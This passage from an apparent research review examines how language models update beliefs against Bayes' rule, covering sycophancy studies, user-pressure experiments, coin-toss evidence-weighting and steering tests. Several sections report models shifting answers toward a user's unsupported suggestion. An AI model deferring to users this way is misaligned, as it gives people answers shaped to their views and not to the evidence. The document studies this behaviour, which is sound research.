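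Finally, the readings at the answer slot need a check against what the model writes. Yao and colleagues let each model continue from the slot and compared the letter it wrote with the most probable letter at the slot. For sentences that endorsed or mentioned an option, the two letters conflicted in less than 1% of cases for every checkpoint. However, Mistral's base model wrote no letter in up to a tenth of its replies on one dataset.

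That check covers only short answers. If a model reasons before answering, a new sentence may look decisive at the answer slot, but the model may still recover from it while reasoning. The model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment usually recovered from an inserted error. For such a model, the check has to compare final answers resampled with and without the new sentence.

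## Whether a belief moved by the right amount

A large shift in belief can be a reasonable response to strong evidence, and a small one can be an overreaction to a remark that carries no information. Bayes' rule gives the usual standard for telling these apart. For a claim H and new evidence E, its log-odds form is

ln[P(H | E) / P(not H | E)] = ln[P(H) / P(not H)] + ln[P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the posterior, the belief after the evidence, and the first term on the right is the prior, the belief before it. The last term is the justified shift in log-odds. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

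Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a patient has a disease. A test then comes back positive, as it does for 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the log-odds should rise by ln 8 = 2.08, from −0.85 to 1.23, which is a probability of 77%. In log-odds, a model that moves to 60% has moved about three fifths as far as it should, and one that moves to 95% has moved almost twice as far.

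The same calculation applies to a user who suggests an answer. Suppose a question has four options, and the user names the right one with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong ones. The log-odds of the suggested option should then change by ln[3r/(1 − r)].

| How often the user is right | Likelihood ratio | Justified push |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 1.50 |
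| 78% | 10.6 | 2.36 |
| 95% | 57 | 4.04 |

The suggestion in the earlier example left the answer unchanged but gave its option a push of 2.35, which would be the right amount if the user were right about 78% of the time. If the user is right less often than chance, the suggestion should make the option less likely. Yao and colleagues' models failed this test, because even the unreliable stranger's claim raised the option's log-odds.

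These figures assume that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both rely on the same textbook, the user's agreement with it adds little evidence.

### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that Bayes' rule would determine the size of an update if we knew the model's initial confidence and how informative the source was, but that we usually don't. In most conversations, nobody knows the likelihood ratio, such as how often people write "I'm fairly sure it's B" when B is right relative to how often they write it when B is wrong.

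One solution is to ask the model for its prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior they imply, and compare it with the posterior the model states. This needs no answer key, but it tests only self-consistency. A model that greatly overrates horoscopes as evidence can pass if its stated posterior matches the one its mistaken likelihoods imply.

The calculated posterior can also be sensitive to the exact values of small probabilities. In the disease example, changing the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% raises the posterior from 77% to 87%. Models often write round numbers, so rounding alone could produce an apparent error of this size.

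The other solution is to use an artificial task whose probabilities the researcher controls. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, used two-player poker. They calculated one posterior from the cards alone and another from the cards and the opponent's actions. Over 1,084 readings, Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs were closer to the cards-only posterior, by a small but statistically clear margin. The model therefore seems to have given the opponent's actions too little weight.

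### How far an opinion moves a model

In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues compare models' belief updates with the models' own stated likelihoods. The questions have no obvious numerical answer: how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is acceptable in a given culture. Each model states a prior for an outcome, how probable some evidence would be if that outcome were true and if it were false, and a posterior after the evidence.

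The models gave the posterior under three prompts. The neutral prompt contained only the case and the evidence. The second added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the third attributed the same belief to the user. Comparing the last two shows how much more an opinion influences the posterior when it is the user's.

The framework measures Bayesian error and the change in log-odds between conditions. Bayesian error is the root-mean-square difference between the stated posterior and the one calculated from the model's own numbers.

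| Model | Log-odds change, neutral to named person | Log-odds change, named person to user | Error, neutral | Error, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.454 | 0.422 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.269 | 0.273 |

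Replacing the named person with the user would move the smallest Llama from 50% to 76%, but GPT-4o mini only to 52%. GPT-4o mini responded mainly to the fact that someone held the opinion. The models were inconsistent even without social influence. Every model's error was already large in the neutral condition, and the user's opinion changed it by at most 0.06. Noise in the stated numbers must account for part of the error.

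The size of a shift alone does not show whether a model's reasoning got worse. Suppose a model's own numbers imply a posterior of 57%. If it states 70% and the user's opinion raises this to 80%, the error grows from 13 to 23 points. If it states 45% and the opinion raises this to 55%, the error shrinks from 12 points to 2, although the user gave no reason. Atwell and colleagues call such improvements right for the wrong reason.

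They report that sycophancy increases error when a model has already moved its belief too far, and usually reduces error when the model has not moved it far enough. The first half of this result is true by construction, because it covers cases in which the stated posterior was already too high and then rose further.

The calculated posterior also uses only the original evidence and leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gives some weight to a well-informed user counts as less rational. The named person is only a partial control because a user may know more or less about the case than a stranger with a common first name.

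Atwell and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by rescaling the priors to match known outcomes and shifting the posteriors by the same amount in log-odds. This reduced Bayesian error, but it leaves the gap between the stated and justified shifts unchanged in log-odds. The error falls only because the same gap corresponds to a smaller difference in probability.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent posteriors cut the user's extra influence from 1.16 to 0.12, but the named person's influence rose from −0.04 to 0.66. Much of the effect had moved from the user to the named person, and the total shift fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

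### Separating evidence from pressure

A user often supplies a fact and a preference in the same message. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, vary the two independently. In one scenario, the claim is that a patient should receive antibiotics. The prompt may contain a relevant clinical fact or an irrelevant detail, and a stakeholder who demands a particular conclusion or one who demands nothing. This gives four prompts, and the effect of evidence is its average effect with and without pressure:

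E = ½ × [(effect of evidence without pressure) + (effect of evidence with pressure)]

The effect of pressure, P, is the same average with the roles of evidence and pressure swapped. The researchers wrote 36 scenarios. The evidence and the pressure both favoured the claim in half of them and both opposed it in the other half. A positive effect always means that the belief moved in the intended direction.

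The table gives the results with 95% intervals. Stated probabilities are in percentage points. For choices and recommended actions, the figure is the share of paired comparisons in which the response moved the intended way, minus the share in which it moved the other way.

| Model and response | Evidence | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stated probability | 5.6 (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.6) |
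| Qwen3-8B, choice | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Qwen3-8B, action | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated probability | 0.6 (−7.8 to 9.0) | −8.6 (−13.8 to −3.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, action | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.08) |

Evidence affected Qwen's choice between opposing and supporting the claim more than pressure did, but pressure had a larger effect on its recommended action. The average effect of evidence on Llama's stated probability was near zero because opposite results cancelled out. Evidence for a claim tended to raise the probability, but evidence against a claim often raised it too. Llama may have responded partly to the presence of a new fact, regardless of whether that fact supported the claim.

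The results depend heavily on the set-up. The estimated effect of pressure on Qwen's choices was −0.13 when the control stakeholder encouraged the model to consider the evidence, and 0.08 when the control stakeholder gave no such encouragement. In the second comparison, evidence also outweighed pressure in Qwen's recommended actions, the reverse of the result in the table. This is probably because the table uses sampling settings shared with Llama, with reasoning turned off.

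Guo and Cui also tested instructions to resist pressure, on 12 of the scenarios. In Gemma 3 12B, the instructions lowered the signed effect of pressure on stated probability by 9.0 points but raised the average size of the movement in either direction by 6.7 points. Some answers had started to move against the pressure, so it still influenced them, even though the smaller signed effect looks like better resistance.

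The design shows which kind of message changed a model's belief, but it can't show whether the belief changed by the right amount, because nobody assigned a likelihood ratio to the clinical fact.

### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

A model that gives in to a user may be seeking approval, or it may treat any claim in the prompt as evidence and give the user's claim too much weight. Shapira and colleagues tested these explanations on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions the models had answered correctly, added support for a plausible wrong option, and varied who endorsed that option.

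Credible outside sources, such as an expert or a reference work, changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, the models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply made little difference. The user had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party, which agrees with *BASIL*.

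These results are evidence against the model changing its answers mainly to win approval. They also show that updates change in the right direction as a source becomes more reliable, but not that the updates are the right size. A source's stated accuracy would let us calculate directly how much a belief should move, but the results compare how often answers changed, which also depends on how firmly the model held them.

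Resistance to users had a drawback. The researchers added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the right answer to each, so that half of all suggestions were correct.

| Answers changed to match the suggestion | User | Source described as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most suggestions from a trustworthy source. The gap between that source and the user was 6 points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. A very firm starting answer could explain the smaller gap even if both models judge sources the same way. To hold firmness constant, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with and without instructions against sycophancy. The instructions made the models update less towards both the user and trustworthy sources.

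They then looked for a shared mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely. Sycophancy fell, and performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. When they chose weights using examples of reliable sources instead, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights, so the overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but incomplete.

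### The weight of a belief

How far a prediction should shift also depends on how much evidence already supports it. In the earlier coin example, one more head raises the ideal observer's prediction from 0.50 to 0.60 after two tosses, but only to 0.51 after forty. The likelihood ratio of that head, for the claim that the next toss will also be heads, is 1.5 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, which justifies log-odds shifts of 0.41 and 0.05.

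Firmness cannot distinguish these two beliefs, since neither outcome has a lead. In their study of coin tosses, Li and colleagues measure the difference as the weight of a belief, the number of new observations that a current prediction is worth. They present a model with evidence that a proportion π of earlier tosses were heads, then add m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. Repeating this with different proportions, they fit

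prediction afterwards = c + aπ + Sκ

where a is the influence of the old evidence, S the influence of the new, and c a constant. The weight is

w = m × a/S

After n old tosses and m new ones, the ideal observer predicts (nπ + mκ + 1)/(n + m + 2). The slopes are therefore a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), and the weight w is n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.195 and w is 64. A model with a = 0.50 and S = 0.40 would have a weight of 20, so it would treat the 64 old tosses as if there were only 20. A readout that squeezes all its numbers towards 0.5 shrinks both slopes by the same factor and leaves the weight unchanged.

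### What 64 observations are worth

The main test gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same evidence in two forms, a record of the 64 outcomes in order and a summary with only the number of heads and tails. For the ideal observer, both count as 64 observations.

The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. These questions should also give the same weight. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

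| Model | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | not readable | not readable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
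| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated the record as worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary as worth 9 to 151. Llama's figure of 25 is unreliable because its estimate of the next 100 tosses barely changed with the record. Larger models did not give weights closer to 64. The largest model treated the same summary as 9 observations when asked one question and 25 when asked the other.

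A model can therefore give nearly the same estimate from two prompts but respond differently to the same new evidence. Li and colleagues selected records and summaries that produced estimates of the next toss within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8 27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. In Qwen3 32B, the two estimates moved by similar amounts.

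Even the layout of the evidence affected how far estimates moved. For three models, with belief measured by the probability they gave the next outcome, estimates barely moved after 16 new tosses that continued on the same line as the old record. Stating new evidence as a count moved most models' estimates about twice as far as listing the same outcomes.

### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues suggest that these results occur because a model makes a new estimate from the text in its context each time it answers, rather than carrying forward a count of its evidence. The weight of its belief then depends on how much evidence it recovers when it rereads the text. They tested this explanation in two ways.

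First, they used steering to install an answer that the text didn't support. The steering direction was the difference between a model's activations for records with 75% heads and for records with 25% heads. They added it once, at the end of a record, and then showed the model 16 new tosses. The table compares the share of the installed difference that remained after those tosses with the share that remained when the difference came from real records.

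| Model | Installed by steering | From real records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | at most 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | at most 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, steered at 16 positions | 0.40 | 0.29 |

In the two smaller models, the new tosses removed most of the installed belief. A neutral passage of the same length left it in place, so the models were responding to the evidence and not just to more text. Qwen3.8 27B kept the belief after the new tosses. Its architecture is different, with most layers carrying a running state forward, but it is also newer, so the cause is uncertain. In a separate test, adding the difference between long and short records did not give a short record the weight of a long one.

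In the second test, models could reason before answering. Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Both forms of evidence were then worth 58 to 67 observations. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the mistaken total, which supports the explanation that the weight comes from the written text.

Among three commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64. Outside researchers can see only these models' replies, and Opus 5.5 always reasons before replying, so the results don't show where the correct weight comes from.

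All of this concerns coin tosses, where a summary can preserve everything relevant. Li and colleagues also made predictions about the larger models in advance. Their predictions about what determines the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form of the dependence held in only three of eight. In any system that replaces a long conversation with a summary, the summary may preserve the model's current answer but make that answer much easier or harder to change.

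### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results from other coin experiments. Models broadly followed Bayesian updates as they saw more tosses, and most deviations came from a biased starting belief. That result is compatible with the weights above. If every toss comes from the same coin, a model that gives old tosses too little weight can still predict roughly the right rate, because recent tosses show that rate too. The error becomes visible when new evidence conflicts with old.

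Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, also report that larger models are more consistent. They read priors, likelihoods and posteriors from token probabilities in separate conversations and combined them into a Bayesian coherence coefficient, the correlation between the observed changes in log-odds and the changes that the likelihood ratios imply. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the same coefficient. Because a correlation ignores scale, a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. A high coefficient therefore shows that stronger evidence causes larger shifts, but not that the shifts are the right size.

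Falck, Wang and Holmes tested a different requirement in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions they would make after each possible next observation. After one head in two tosses, the predicted chance of heads is 0.5. It would rise to 0.6 after another head or fall to 0.4 after a tail, which averages 0.5. The models violated this rule, and their uncertainty didn't fall with more data as it should. A later study, *From Drift to Coherence*, found that predictions drift most at first and settle after enough rounds of resampling.

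In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models received hypotheses, priors and experimental results, and had to report a posterior. Reasoning greatly reduced the error in all three models tested with it, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten experiments. The remaining errors were mainly arithmetic mistakes. Modern reasoning models also gave largely coherent probabilities within one conversation, but probabilities collected from separate conversations often conflicted. Comparing probabilities across conversations can therefore make a model's updating look worse than it is within a single conversation.

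Consistency with Bayes' rule does not guarantee good predictions. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence and measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities describe the world inaccurately.

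A model with mistaken likelihoods can lose accuracy by following them exactly. Suppose its prior is 30% and it assigns a piece of evidence a likelihood ratio of 20, when the true ratio is 4. The correct posterior is 63%. An exact Bayesian update on the model's own numbers gives 90%, while a cautious rule that moves only half as far in log-odds gives 66%. A self-consistency test would rate the exact update as perfect and the cautious one as far too small, even though the cautious one is much closer to the correct posterior.
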